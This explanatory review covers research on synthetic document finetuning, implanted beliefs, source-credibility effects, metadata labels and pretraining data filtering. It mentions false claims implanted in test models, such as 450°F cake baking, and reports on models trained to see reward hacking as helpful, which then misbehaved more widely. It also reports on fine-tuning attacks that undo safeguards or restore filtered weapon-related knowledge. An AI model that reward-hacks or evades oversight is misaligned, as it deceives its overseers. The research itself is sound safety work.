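The researchers define belief depth as how much an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary pretraining, and they measure three parts of it.

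Generality means that the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. One of the false claims is that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and skipped ambiguous answers. Generality is close to what Krasheninnikov and colleagues mean by internalising a statement.

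A belief is robust if it survives a challenge. To test this, the researchers told the model that its fine-tuning data had contained a falsehood and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a passage that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, which can reason in writing before it answers, longer reasoning made almost no difference. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

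The researchers tested whether the model's activations for an implanted claim resemble those for a true statement. They trained a linear probe to separate true from false answers to 200 general knowledge questions, then applied it to the implanted claims. Except for the most egregious claims, the probe mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the fact it had replaced as false. A stricter test implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in Llama 3.1 8B and searched for any linear feature that could separate the implanted falsehoods from the truths. It identified most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the training data and three of the five about earlier events.

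SDF did well on all three parts, except with egregious claims. When the researchers put a claim in the prompt instead, the model used it in related tasks but often abandoned it under pressure. (Sutradhar and Roger use the same three parts to assess a variant of SDF that trains one model to believe whatever facts its prompt supplies.)

A belief can pass the behavioural tests and still fail to affect later training in the expected way. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents about reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The documents presented reward hacking as a helpful way to expose those flaws, and afterwards the model endorsed this view, even in debate. They then trained the model by trial and error on coding problems that it could pass by cheating. Models that learn to cheat like this often start to misbehave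 in other ways. Telling the model in its prompt that cheating was acceptable prevented this wider misbehaviour, but the implanted belief did not. Misalignment scores for models with the belief ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had neither the documents nor the instruction. Two sets of documents with equal belief scores might therefore differ in effects that the tests of belief depth don't measure.

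### The same documents with different names

For the credibility test, the researchers took their finished synthetic documents and asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to change them as little as possible. They made four versions:

- The first replaced all invented people and institutions with well-known, credible ones.
- The second used believable invented ones.
- The third removed every affiliation and other mark of credibility, real or invented.
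- The fourth replaced technical language with lay language.

For the baking claim, the first three versions would amount to quoting a real cookery school, an invented one or none at all.

These three versions made no difference to how strongly the model believed the claims. Lay language lowered belief on some measures, most clearly on Context Comparison, in which the model sees the full true and false universe contexts and picks the one more likely to be correct. Both contexts are highly technical, so the false one may have been less familiar to a model trained on plain-language documents. The rewriting also made many documents more generic. The drop fits the preference for newspapers and scientific reports that Li and colleagues found, but it is weak evidence that the model treated technical language as a sign of a useful document.

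An important limitation of the test is that none of the versions looked disreputable. It compared famous names with no names, whereas the tag experiment compared a good record with a bad one. If large models learn readily from any source without a bad record, as Pythia did from the never-seen tag, removing the names from a document should not reduce how much they learn from it, and only a discredited source would make a difference. The documents with famous names also never contradicted those without them, so the test can't show which the model would favour in a conflict.

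### Documents with a warning attached

Another experiment in *Believe It or Not* did use documents that no careful reader would trust. Each began with a warning that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version of the warning also pointed out which parts were untrue, and another version called the document a fake from "Makebelievistan".

The warnings weakened the model's belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the more plausible ones. Yet when the researchers asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily spotted the warnings and identified the documents as false.

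The original Llama model also rated synthetic documents without warnings as very likely to be machine-generated on most topics, often nearly as likely as those with warnings, and then absorbed their claims in training. The researchers suggest that the model may not assess how genuine a document is while it trains, or may do so without much effect on what it learns.

These results also bear on the view that the tags just came to mean "is" and "is not". A model that took in the plain meaning of its training documents would have disbelieved every claim that came with a warning.

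One kind of label did prevent the model from absorbing the claims. The researchers trained on synthetic conversations with a prompt that called the claim false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer believed the claim. They suggest that training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The same instruction worked less well at the top of a document. It prevented belief in egregious claims and reduced belief on Context Comparison, but the model still absorbed the other claims. What comes before a text can change what the model retains from it, though saying that the text is false is often not enough.

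### What did affect belief

To test how document quality affects belief, the researchers started with a poor set of documents. These sometimes contradicted the universe context, referred to the claim only vaguely, and contained obvious signs of automatic generation, such as placeholders for names. Claude then revised the set several times, each time with a different aim. Belief in the claim rose substantially when Claude made the documents more consistent with the universe context, or made them support the claim more clearly and directly. Making them more realistic raised it much less.

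The researchers varied the diversity of the documents by changing how many different prompts they used to generate them, while keeping the number of documents at 40,000. Using more prompts barely changed the answers to direct questions but greatly improved scores on the tests of generality. This fits Berglund and colleagues' finding that paraphrases worked better than identical copies.

Belief also depended on the number of documents. The researchers tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000, and belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 (1 million to 5 million tokens). For subtle falsehoods and earlier events, belief was already high at 10,000 on the easier tests. Scores kept rising beyond 10,000 for egregious claims and on Context Comparison. Repeating a smaller set of documents for the same number of training steps worked well for plausible claims, but for one egregious claim, cutting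 the set from 40,000 to 2,000 reduced belief from 80% to 50%.

Much of the variation in how strongly the model believed the claims after SDF came from how plausible it found each one beforehand. To measure plausibility, the researchers gave the original model multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option, and recorded the log probability it assigned to the false one. This accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in belief between claims on most measures (r² near 0.6). The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted belief less well. The exact figure is uncertain because there were only 24 claims and one of the belief measures reused the same multiple-choice questions.

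A careful reader would weigh both a claim's plausibility and the record of whoever makes it. The model's beliefs depended heavily on plausibility and hardly at all on the names in the documents. But the two effects can't be compared directly, because plausibility varied between claims, while the names varied within the documents about each claim.

### Why the tag result may not have carried over

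Several hypotheses could explain why random tags changed what Pythia learned while famous institutions made no difference to Llama, but no experiment has yet distinguished between them.

The names may be too weakly tied to usefulness in pretraining. A famous university's name appears in accurate reports, but also in hoaxes, satire and advertisements. In the tag experiments, less reliable tags produced a smaller gap. An article may also name its experts only after making the claim, which could weaken the cue further, as placing tags at the end of a definition did.

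The fine-tuning may also have erased a preference the model started with. Every synthetic document about a claim agrees with thousands of others, whichever names it contains, so the training data quickly provides consistent evidence that documents with no names are reliable too. Li and colleagues found that the preference for newspapers over novels disappeared once the fine-tuning data supported both styles equally.

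Another possibility is that there were too many documents for a small effect to show. Suppose famous names made each document count for 25% more. Then 40,000 documents would have the effect of 50,000, which would hardly matter for a plausible claim that the model already believed after 10,000. With 4,000 documents, the effect would be that of 5,000, and the difference might be visible because belief is still rising in that range. The number of documents can't easily hide a large effect, though, because scores on Context Comparison were still improving at 10,000 documents and that test was sensitive enough to detect the change to lay language.

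The effect may occur only in toy data, where the cues are much more conspicuous than in ordinary text. It might also fade in models with more than 7 billion parameters, the largest that Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested, although among Pythia models, only the larger ones showed it.

An experiment could combine the two designs by first fine-tuning a large model on realistic articles from two invented institutes, one whose reports agree with the rest of the data and one whose reports do not. Researchers would then use SDF to teach the model new claims from each institute, varying the number of documents per claim from a few hundred to 40,000. If the model absorbed more from the consistent institute's documents, that would suggest that large models can learn such a preference and that famous names are just a poor cue. If the difference appeared only with few documents, saturation would probably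 explain why the original test missed it. No difference at any number of documents would favour the view that the effect is limited to toy data.

### Credible sources in the prompt

Large models respond much more clearly to a source's credibility when the source and the claim are both in the prompt. Schuster and colleagues showed 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, pairs of tables that described the same fictional person, building or event and differed in one detail. The models then chose between the two details in a multiple-choice question. The researchers compared each model's answer with and without sources attached to the tables:

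source preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 55% when neither table has a source. If this rises to 75% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, the preference for the government agency is 20 percentage points. The researchers averaged this difference over 7,440 pairs, each shown in both orders because models tend to favour one position.

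All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Eleven ranked both types of institution (government agencies and newspapers) above both types of individual (named people and social media users). Agreement between the models' rankings of the four types averaged 0.74 on Kendall's W, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. Eleven models kept the same ranking when they could also answer that the question could not be settled.

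This is recognition, the first of the three things that "trusting" a source can mean. It doesn't show stronger learning, because the model can see the source label when it answers and its weights don't change. In SDF, the model must answer without the documents, so credibility can affect the answer only if it affected what the model learned in training. The experiment with warnings shows that recognition and learning can differ greatly.

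Even in the prompt, repetition can outweigh credibility. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against social media evidence for the opposite answer, which they presented in three ways. They measured how far each arrangement moved the models from their preference when each side had a single source:

| Social media evidence | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two users | 33.9 points |
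| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 points |
| One table, attributed to two users | 6.2 points |

Showing the social media table twice made all the models favour that source over the government, even when both copies came from the same user. When a single table named two users, the models still favoured the government. The models therefore responded mostly to repeated text and much less to the number of people who agreed. Instructions to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. For one small model, fine-tuning combined with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by almost 80%.

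The preference for some sources is also much weaker among real news sites. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 models and 132 sites, whose reliability was scored with a composite of published ratings. The researchers asked the models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named site had given a different figure. When two sites gave the same figure, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable site only 51% to 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. Larger and newer models did no better. The size of the change correlated slightly more with a site's popularity (0.07) than with its reliability (0.03).

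Poor knowledge of the sites explains only part of this. When the models were asked to rate the sites first, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with the composite, but the changes in their answers correlated at only 0.46 with their own ratings. The contrast with Schuster and colleagues' results is probably due to the test design as well as the models. A government agency and an anonymous user differ more obviously than two news sites do, and the models had no prior answers about the fictional facts.

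Models can also give weight to sources that deserve none. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor, a friend or a dog favoured a certain answer. The professor had the most influence, and the friend and the dog had about equal influence. The researchers then told two of the models how often the source was right. If the models fully believed the stated figure, raising it from 5% to 95% should increase the log-odds of the suggested answer by 5.89. The log-odds rose by 1.46 in one model and 0.40 in the other. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the log-odds by about 0.44, which multiplies the odds by roughly 1.5. Larger models may discount bad sources better, since these have only 2 to 4 billion parameters.

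How much a model trusts a source with a good record can depend on the topic. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models the records of two fictional villagers who forecast river levels, one right in 18 weeks out of 20 and the other in 10. Each villager then explained other events in the village, such as a recurring fever. When the explanations were natural, five of the models rated the better forecaster's claim 18 to 30 points more credible on a 100-point scale. When the explanations involved spirits, the difference was at most 6 points. If usefulness in pretraining also depends on topic, a famous university's name would be a poor guide to whether a document about oven temperatures is worth learning from.

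## Do source and quality labels help a model learn from pretraining data?

Putting labels in front of training documents, known as metadata conditioning, can help a language model learn more from the same amount of text, although researchers disagree about which labels help and why. A label such as a web address has two advantages over the famous names in *Believe It or Not*: it comes before the text, and it always has the same form. This makes it more like the tags that changed what Pythia learned.

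The evidence also comes from pretraining, whereas most of the experiments so far used fine-tuning. But it consists mainly of benchmark scores, which measure how much a model learned overall, not which documents it learned from.

### Useful biographies among junk

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each biography covers a person's date and city of birth, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. The researchers drew the facts at random, so they could calculate how much information the biographies contain. Apart from the name, each person accounts for about 47.6 bits. They measured what a model had learned by its capacity ratio:

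capacity ratio = bits of knowledge stored / number of parameters

To estimate the bits stored, they took the number of bits needed to specify the people in the data and subtracted the loss that the model still had on their names and facts. A model with 100 million parameters that stores 220 million bits has a capacity ratio of 2.2. Across a wide range of sizes, models reached about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each person, and about 1 bit after 100. (An exposure is one appearance of a person's facts in training, usually in new wording.)

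The researchers then diluted the data. Only one-eighth of the training tokens came from these useful biographies, and the other seven-eighths came from junk, which consisted of biographies of 100 million other people. Training lasted eight times as long, so the model still saw each useful person as often as before. In some runs, a special token marked the start of every useful biography. The last column compares the model's capacity for useful facts with its capacity after 100 exposures without junk:

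| Training data | Exposures per useful person | Relative capacity |
|---|---|---|
| No junk | 100 | 1 |
| Junk, no mark | 100 | About 1/20 |
| Junk, no mark | 300 | About 1/3 |
| Junk, no mark | 1,000 | About 1/1.3 |
| Junk, useful text marked | 100 | About 1/2 |
| Junk, useful text marked | 300 | About 1 |

At 100 exposures, the mark increased the amount a model stored roughly tenfold. A model that could store 100 million bits without junk would store about 5 million with junk but no mark, and 50 million with both. With the mark, the model still needed three times as many exposures to match one trained without junk.

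The useful and junk biographies came from the same generator and were equally fictional, so truth could not explain any difference between them. They differed only in how often each person reappeared, which isolates document usefulness almost completely. With 200,000 useful people, the training data would contain 20 million useful biographies and about 140 million junk ones, with each junk person appearing only once or twice. Knowing the facts about a useful person helps the model predict 99 other biographies, compared with almost none for a junk person.

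When the junk seven-eighths of the data was highly repetitive, drawn from biographies of only 1,000 people, it did not reduce the model's capacity for useful facts. The harm therefore came from many new facts that were rarely repeated, not just from the amount of irrelevant text. Marking the junk worked as well as marking the useful biographies, which suggests that the model mainly needed some way to tell them apart.

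Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can detect which sources are rich in knowledge and prioritize them. Of the pretraining experiments, theirs comes closest to showing implicit meta-learning, but it has no equivalent of Stage 2. They tested the model on people whose biographies had appeared many times with the mark in training. They didn't test whether it learned more about new people whose biographies carried the mark than about new people whose biographies appeared equally often without it. The mark may have stopped junk from overwriting useful facts without making the model learn more from new biographies that carried it.

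### Web addresses in front of web pages

Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that a web address such as wikipedia.org could replace their special token. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ordinary web pages, using metadata conditioning then cooldown (MeCo).

For the first 90% of training, each document starts with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", then a blank line, then the text. The model can use the address to predict the text, but the loss counts only the document's own tokens. In early tests, including the address tokens in the loss slightly hurt the model's later performance. For the last 10%, the cooldown, documents have no address, so that the model learns to work without one. A model that skipped the cooldown and saw addresses throughout training averaged only 50.3% on benchmarks when tested without them,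 compared with 55.7% for standard training.

With the cooldown, the average across ten knowledge and reasoning benchmarks rose to 56.7%. These models had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average, so MeCo used 33% less data. The gain varied by benchmark, with accuracy rising by 5.2 points on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and falling by 1.6 points on questions about social situations.

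One point is a small difference, since the ten-benchmark average has a standard error of about half a point with 1,000 questions per benchmark. Gao and colleagues also had enough compute for only one run per setting. But chance is an unlikely explanation, because MeCo also helped models with 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and models trained on two other collections of web text.

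The addresses did not make the model better at predicting ordinary text, so the average loss did not capture whatever they improved. On held-out documents, the model's perplexity (a measure that rises with the loss) was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the standard model trained on as many tokens and 12.9 for the one trained on 240 billion tokens.

### Does the model need to understand the address?

To find out what the addresses contribute, Gao and colleagues replaced them with other labels and repeated the training:

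| Label | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 55.7 |
| Site address, such as en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
| Full address of the page | 56.8 |
| Ending only, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| The most common 0.2% of addresses, others "unknown" | 56.4 |
| A random string for each site | 56.7 |
| A topic of two or three words, written by a language model | 56.6 |

Random strings worked as well as real addresses when documents from the same site shared a string, so the benefit did not depend on the address's meaning. The researchers conclude that labels help mainly by grouping documents.

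This doesn't show how the model uses the groups. Gao and colleagues suggest that it might learn which groups are useful and prioritise their documents, or it might use the groups to organise what it learns without learning which ones are better. The use of random strings doesn't favour either explanation, because the tags in the Pythia experiments were also random strings and the model still learned which one was reliable.

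The most common 0.2% of addresses cover 42% of the text. A model that saw only those labels did 0.3 points worse than one that saw them all, so rare addresses seem to help too. But a model has little chance to learn a site's record from a handful of pages, which favours grouping addresses. This evidence is weak because the difference is small and comes from single runs.

Models trained with MeCo learn what to expect from particular sites. On CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge, the model answered 53.6% of questions correctly when they were preceded by the address of 4chan, and 60.9% when they were preceded by the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site. The weights were the same in both cases, so the difference shows that the model recognizes a source, but not that it learned more from it.

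### Why one study found that quality scores help and another did not

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) found in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that only addresses helped. Quality scores did not, although they look like a more direct signal of usefulness and developers often compute them anyway. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. Instead of using a cooldown, they left the label empty for a random 10% of the data.

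The model trained with full addresses averaged 47.8% on nine benchmarks with five worked examples in each prompt, compared with 46.7% for standard training. It matched the standard model's final score after only 60 billion tokens. Training with quality scores (46.6%) or with topic and format labels (46.7%) did not improve the average. The researchers also failed to reproduce the benefit of MeCo, which scored 46.7% in their tests, and suggest that differences in data, models and evaluation software may be responsible.

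Later that year, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) reported that quality scores could speed up training as much as addresses, matching 100 billion tokens of standard training after 60 billion. The two papers share an experimental setup but used the score differently, so their results do not really conflict. The earlier paper rounded the score to a whole number, which left only 3, 4 and 5 because FineWeb-Edu leaves out low-scoring pages. The later paper kept one decimal place, which allows 26 values from 2.5 to 5.0.

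The later paper tested every label both before and after the text. Standard training scored 46.7% on the same benchmarks:

| Label | Possible values | Label before text | Label after text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full web address | Very many | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, rounded | 3 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, one decimal place | 26 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, fixed categories | 576 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
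| Topic and format, free description | Unlimited | 47.3 | 47.3 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that labels before the text must be fine-grained to help. This holds for each type of label and fits the weaker result for address endings in MeCo. But the number of possible values can't fully explain the results, because 26 quality scores helped while 576 combinations of topic and format did not. Either quality is more useful to know than topic, or the outcome depends on something else about the labels.

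The comparison is also limited because the failure of rounded scores appears to come from a single run. Both papers report the same result for rounded scores on every benchmark, so the later paper seems to have reused it. Much of the failure comes from CommonsenseQA, where the model trained with rounded scores got 41.0% and the one trained with finer scores got 45.4%. Without this benchmark, the gap between the two models shrinks from 0.7 points to 0.3. Finer labels probably do help more, but it would take several runs with rounded scores to be confident that they don't help at all.

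The benefits of different labels did not add up when the labels were combined. In the earlier experiments, adding a rounded quality score to the address reduced the average to 46.1%, below the average for standard training. In the later experiments, a model trained with both an address and a finer score learned faster at first but ended up about level with a model trained without labels. This is hard to explain if labels help simply by providing information, since two labels provide at least as much information as one.

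### Labels at the end of a document

A label placed after the text comes too late to help the model predict that text. Similarly, tags had less effect when they followed the name.

Fan and colleagues therefore included the labels at the end of documents in the training loss, so the model also had to learn to predict a document's quality, topic or web address from its text. This may encourage the model to keep track of what kind of document it is reading. The best labels in this position were free-form descriptions of topic and format. A model trained with them on 80 billion tokens matched one trained the standard way on 100 billion.

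For quality scores, the effect of granularity reversed. Rounded scores helped slightly in this position and finer ones barely did, although the model learned to predict the finer ones very accurately. The researchers suspect that this task took up too much of the model's training. As evidence, they trained small classifiers to predict a document's topic and quality from each model's activations. Classifiers using the model trained on finer scores predicted quality as well as or slightly better than those using the model trained on rounded scores, but predicted topic less well.

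In a further experiment, the researchers placed the same five new tokens before almost every document, giving the model no information about the documents, and let it learn how to use them. The average rose to 47.1%, a gain about two-thirds as large as that from finer quality scores, whereas a pair of empty markers had made no difference. The model's attention to the five tokens differed between high-quality and low-quality documents, so it seems to have inferred quality from the text and used the tokens to store that information. If so, labels help partly by giving the model a place to store what it can already infer about a document.

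### When labels make a model worse

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which labels do serious harm. They trained models on sequences of symbols from artificial grammars, so they knew each sequence's exact structure. A sequence grows in five steps, each of which replaces every symbol according to one of two sets of rules. This gives 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of rule sets, and the labels identify which sets a sequence used.

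The researchers trained models with labels for none, one, three or all five of the steps. Half the sequences in each labelled dataset had no labels, so the models had plenty of practice without them. At test time, a model received the beginning of a new sequence, with no labels, and had to complete it. These are the shares of completed sequences that obeyed the grammar:

| Steps with labels in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
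|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Models trained with three or five labels almost always failed when the prompt contained only five symbols. Classifiers trained on these models' activations identified the rules no better than chance at that prompt length, while classifiers for the model trained without labels did much better. The difference largely disappeared with longer prompts.

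Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the model's task in two. Without a label, the probability of a continuation y after a prompt x is a sum over the possible labels j:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, j) × P(j | x)

The model has to infer which label would apply, P(j | x), and predict the text given that label, P(y | x, j). Training with labels makes it easier to learn to predict the text, but gives the model less practice at inferring the label.

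Suppose a model has learned from an encyclopedia, where 95% of the answers to some question are accurate, and from a joke site, where 5% are. A user asks the question in an encyclopedic tone. If the model is 90% sure that the encyclopedia is the right context, it gives an accurate answer with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. If it has relied on addresses and can't tell the contexts apart, the probability is only 0.5, even if it knows exactly what each source would write.

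This pattern is weaker in results with real text. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, URLs raised the average score by 1.1 points when the prompt included five worked examples, but by only 0.2 points when it included none. The examples may have helped the model identify the kind of text it was continuing.

There are reasons to be cautious about the grammar results. The benefit with long prompts is small, and the model trained with all five labels never clearly beat the one trained with none. It is also puzzling that the models differed so much in completing sequences, since they all had almost identical losses when they predicted real sequences without labels, even at the fifth symbol. This may be because small errors build up when a model continues from its own output, but the paper doesn't establish that.

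### Larger models and newer labels

The largest published use of such labels appears to be in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report from the AI developer StepFun on a model with 196 billion parameters. StepFun trained it on 17.2 trillion tokens, over 100 times as many as the main MeCo experiment used. StepFun put a readable label before each document, giving its content type (such as code, book or web page), language, subject area and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model was also trained to predict the labels. StepFun then removed the labels from the loss, assuming the model had learned to use them.

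StepFun expected the labels to make the text easier to predict. But its report includes no comparison with a model trained without them, so the model's strong benchmark results are not evidence that the labels helped. The best controlled evidence still comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters.

In a controlled comparison, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026, *MAPLE*) show another way labels can help. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on English-language news, with or without labels for web address, country and continent. The labels were meant to help with questions whose answer depends on location, such as when the school year starts, where September is right for the United States but wrong for Australia.

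Their main test has 1,700 such questions, each paired with a second country where the answer is different. They counted a success when the model favoured the locally correct answer in both countries. All the models in this comparison received the location in the prompt, so only their training differed:

| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
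| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Training with labels helped the models use location, though model size mattered far more. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that models trained with labels predicted held-out news articles better and needed fewer training tokens to reach the same perplexity.

Source labels can help even when no source is better than another. An Australian newspaper and an American one can be equally accurate and useful, but a model will still learn more from both if it can tell which facts belong to which country, because without labels the two papers seem to contradict each other.

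### Learned usefulness or easier prediction?

Labels could help in at least three ways. They could make each document easier to predict, help the model separate facts from different contexts, or teach it to learn more from useful sources. Only the third would be implicit meta-learning.

Easier prediction probably explains part of the benefit of full addresses. An address that ends in "Bill_Gates" reveals some of the words to come, and Fan and colleagues say training loss falls faster with addresses because the model can copy such words. But this can't explain all of the benefit, because the part of the address after the site name reveals the most, yet the average was 46.9% with that part alone, compared with 47.2% with the site name alone and 47.7% with the full address.

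It explains even less about quality scores. A label can't reduce an ideal predictor's average loss on a document by more than the information in the label. A score with 26 possible values contains at most log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. A document of 1,000 tokens has a total loss of about 3,700 bits at a perplexity of 13, so the score could reduce the loss by at most about 0.13%. The reduction could be larger for real models, but in these experiments only addresses made the training loss fall visibly faster. The finer scores improved benchmark results without making the text much easier to predict.

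That is what one would expect if the model learned from the score which documents were worth learning from, but also if the score only helped it organise what it learned. Several results suggest the second explanation. Free descriptions of topic helped as much as quality scores, country labels helped when no source was better than another, and putting the same five tokens before almost every document gave part of the benefit. The junk biographies are the best evidence that models learn which documents are useful, but the useful biographies differed from the junk far more sharply than any website differs from another. Real websites mix useful and useless pages, so a source label is right about usefulness only some of the time.

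The missing experiment is the equivalent of Stage 2 for a model pretrained with labels. Researchers could train such a model on invented facts, all written in the same style and repeated equally often. Half the facts would appear under the address of a site whose pages had been useful in pretraining, and half under the address of a site whose pages had not. The researchers would then ask the model about the facts with no address in the prompt. Using random strings instead of addresses would rule out any effect of the names themselves.

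A higher score for facts from the useful site would not by itself show that the model had learned more from it. The MeCo model that never had a cooldown did badly without addresses, which suggests that a model's recall can depend on the label under which it learned something. The model might have learned the facts from the less useful site but have trouble recalling them without that site's address. The researchers would need to ask every question again with the original address in the prompt. If the gap disappeared, the model had learned both sets of facts, and the context only affected which ones it recalled. If the gap remained, the label would have changed how much the model learned.

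## Should poor documents be removed, labelled or kept?

The best choice depends on what is wrong with the document. There is good experimental support for removing text that teaches dangerous knowledge. Small models have turned out better when developers kept text that displays unwanted behaviour, such as abuse, and labelled it or commented on it. Low-value text is worth removing mainly because training on it wastes computing power. There is little direct evidence about how to handle false claims. Filtering may also make a document's source a weaker cue to its reliability, because it changes how often each source is right in the training data.

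### How developers filter web text

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and discard most of it. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) measured how much text remains after the steps that produce DCLM-Baseline, a well-known filtered dataset. Rules about language, repetition and common English words left 13%. Removing duplicates and pages with low scores from a quality classifier then left 2.1%.

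*Olmo 3* describes a finer-grained method. Its developers sorted web pages into 24 topics, scored each page's quality with a small classifier, and divided each topic into 20 tiers by score. They then chose how much to use from each of the 480 groups, which together held 8 trillion tokens. Because the tiers are relative to the topic, a mediocre page can rank highly if most pages on its topic are worse.

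Filters for harm are separate from filters for quality. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data from the whole pretraining corpus. The two kinds of filter can work against each other. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found that filtering for quality made a model's output more toxic. They also found that filtering out toxic text made the output less toxic but made the model worse at recognising toxic text.

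### Low-value text

Mohri and colleagues tested whether low-quality text harms a model or only wastes computing power. They made five filtered versions of a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. They then trained models of several sizes on the raw sample and on each filtered version, often with many passes through the data, and measured their loss on three cleaner collections, including FineWeb-Edu. With little training, the raw sample gave the worst results. But models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the raw sample than on any filtered version.

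Adding extra web pages to the sample helped even when the words within each page were shuffled. Adding twice as many shuffled pages as ordinary ones lowered the final loss of a model with 330 million parameters. A shuffled page about France still mentions Paris, so it is somewhat useful for predicting other documents.

These results don't mean that developers should stop filtering now. For a model with 1 billion parameters, training on raw text took about one pass to beat training on filtered text when the sample had 670 million tokens, but about ten passes when it had 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that training on the whole archive would overtake training on a fairly loosely filtered version at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far. Small models may never reach the point where unfiltered text works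 better, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that junk used up much of a small model's capacity.

So there is a strong case for removing low-value text to save computing power, but a weak one for removing it to protect a large model. Labelling it might be a good compromise, given the gains from adding web addresses and fine-grained quality scores. But Fan and colleagues labelled pages that had already passed a filter, so their results don't show whether labels would make the rejected pages worth keeping.

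### Dangerous knowledge

Removal works best when the aim is to keep a model from knowing something. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this for biology that could help someone make a weapon, using harmless but related knowledge as a stand-in.

Their filter has two steps. The first looks for terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. Most documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass at once. A small classifier then judges the rest, so that the filter doesn't drop a page just for using the word "pathogen" a few times. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the first step caught, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

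One study trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. On the harder of two tests, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities.

The more important test was whether someone could restore the knowledge by retraining the model. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant science. A determined attacker could train for longer, but O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get than computing power. The collection they used for the attack, together with its tests, cost over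 $200,000 to create.

Filtering has limits, though. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt, for example from a web search. "Circuit breaking", a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt. The tests also used multiple-choice questions to measure factual knowledge, not a model's ability to help with an attack.

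A sufficiently capable model might also learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) raises this possibility, although it found that filtering became more effective as models grew. Its method removes individual tokens rather than whole documents, and it leaves models above 7 billion parameters to future work.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues give a more general argument for removal. If models can use their training data in ways as sophisticated as implicit meta-learning, developers have a reason to leave some information out altogether. They suggest leaving out information that would especially help malicious actors, and information about how developers evaluate and monitor models. Labelling such text as unreliable would not be a safe alternative, because Pythia learned some definitions even when they carried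 a tag that always marked wrong ones. *Deep Ignorance* provides experimental support for removing the first kind of information, but the experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't test the argument for either kind.

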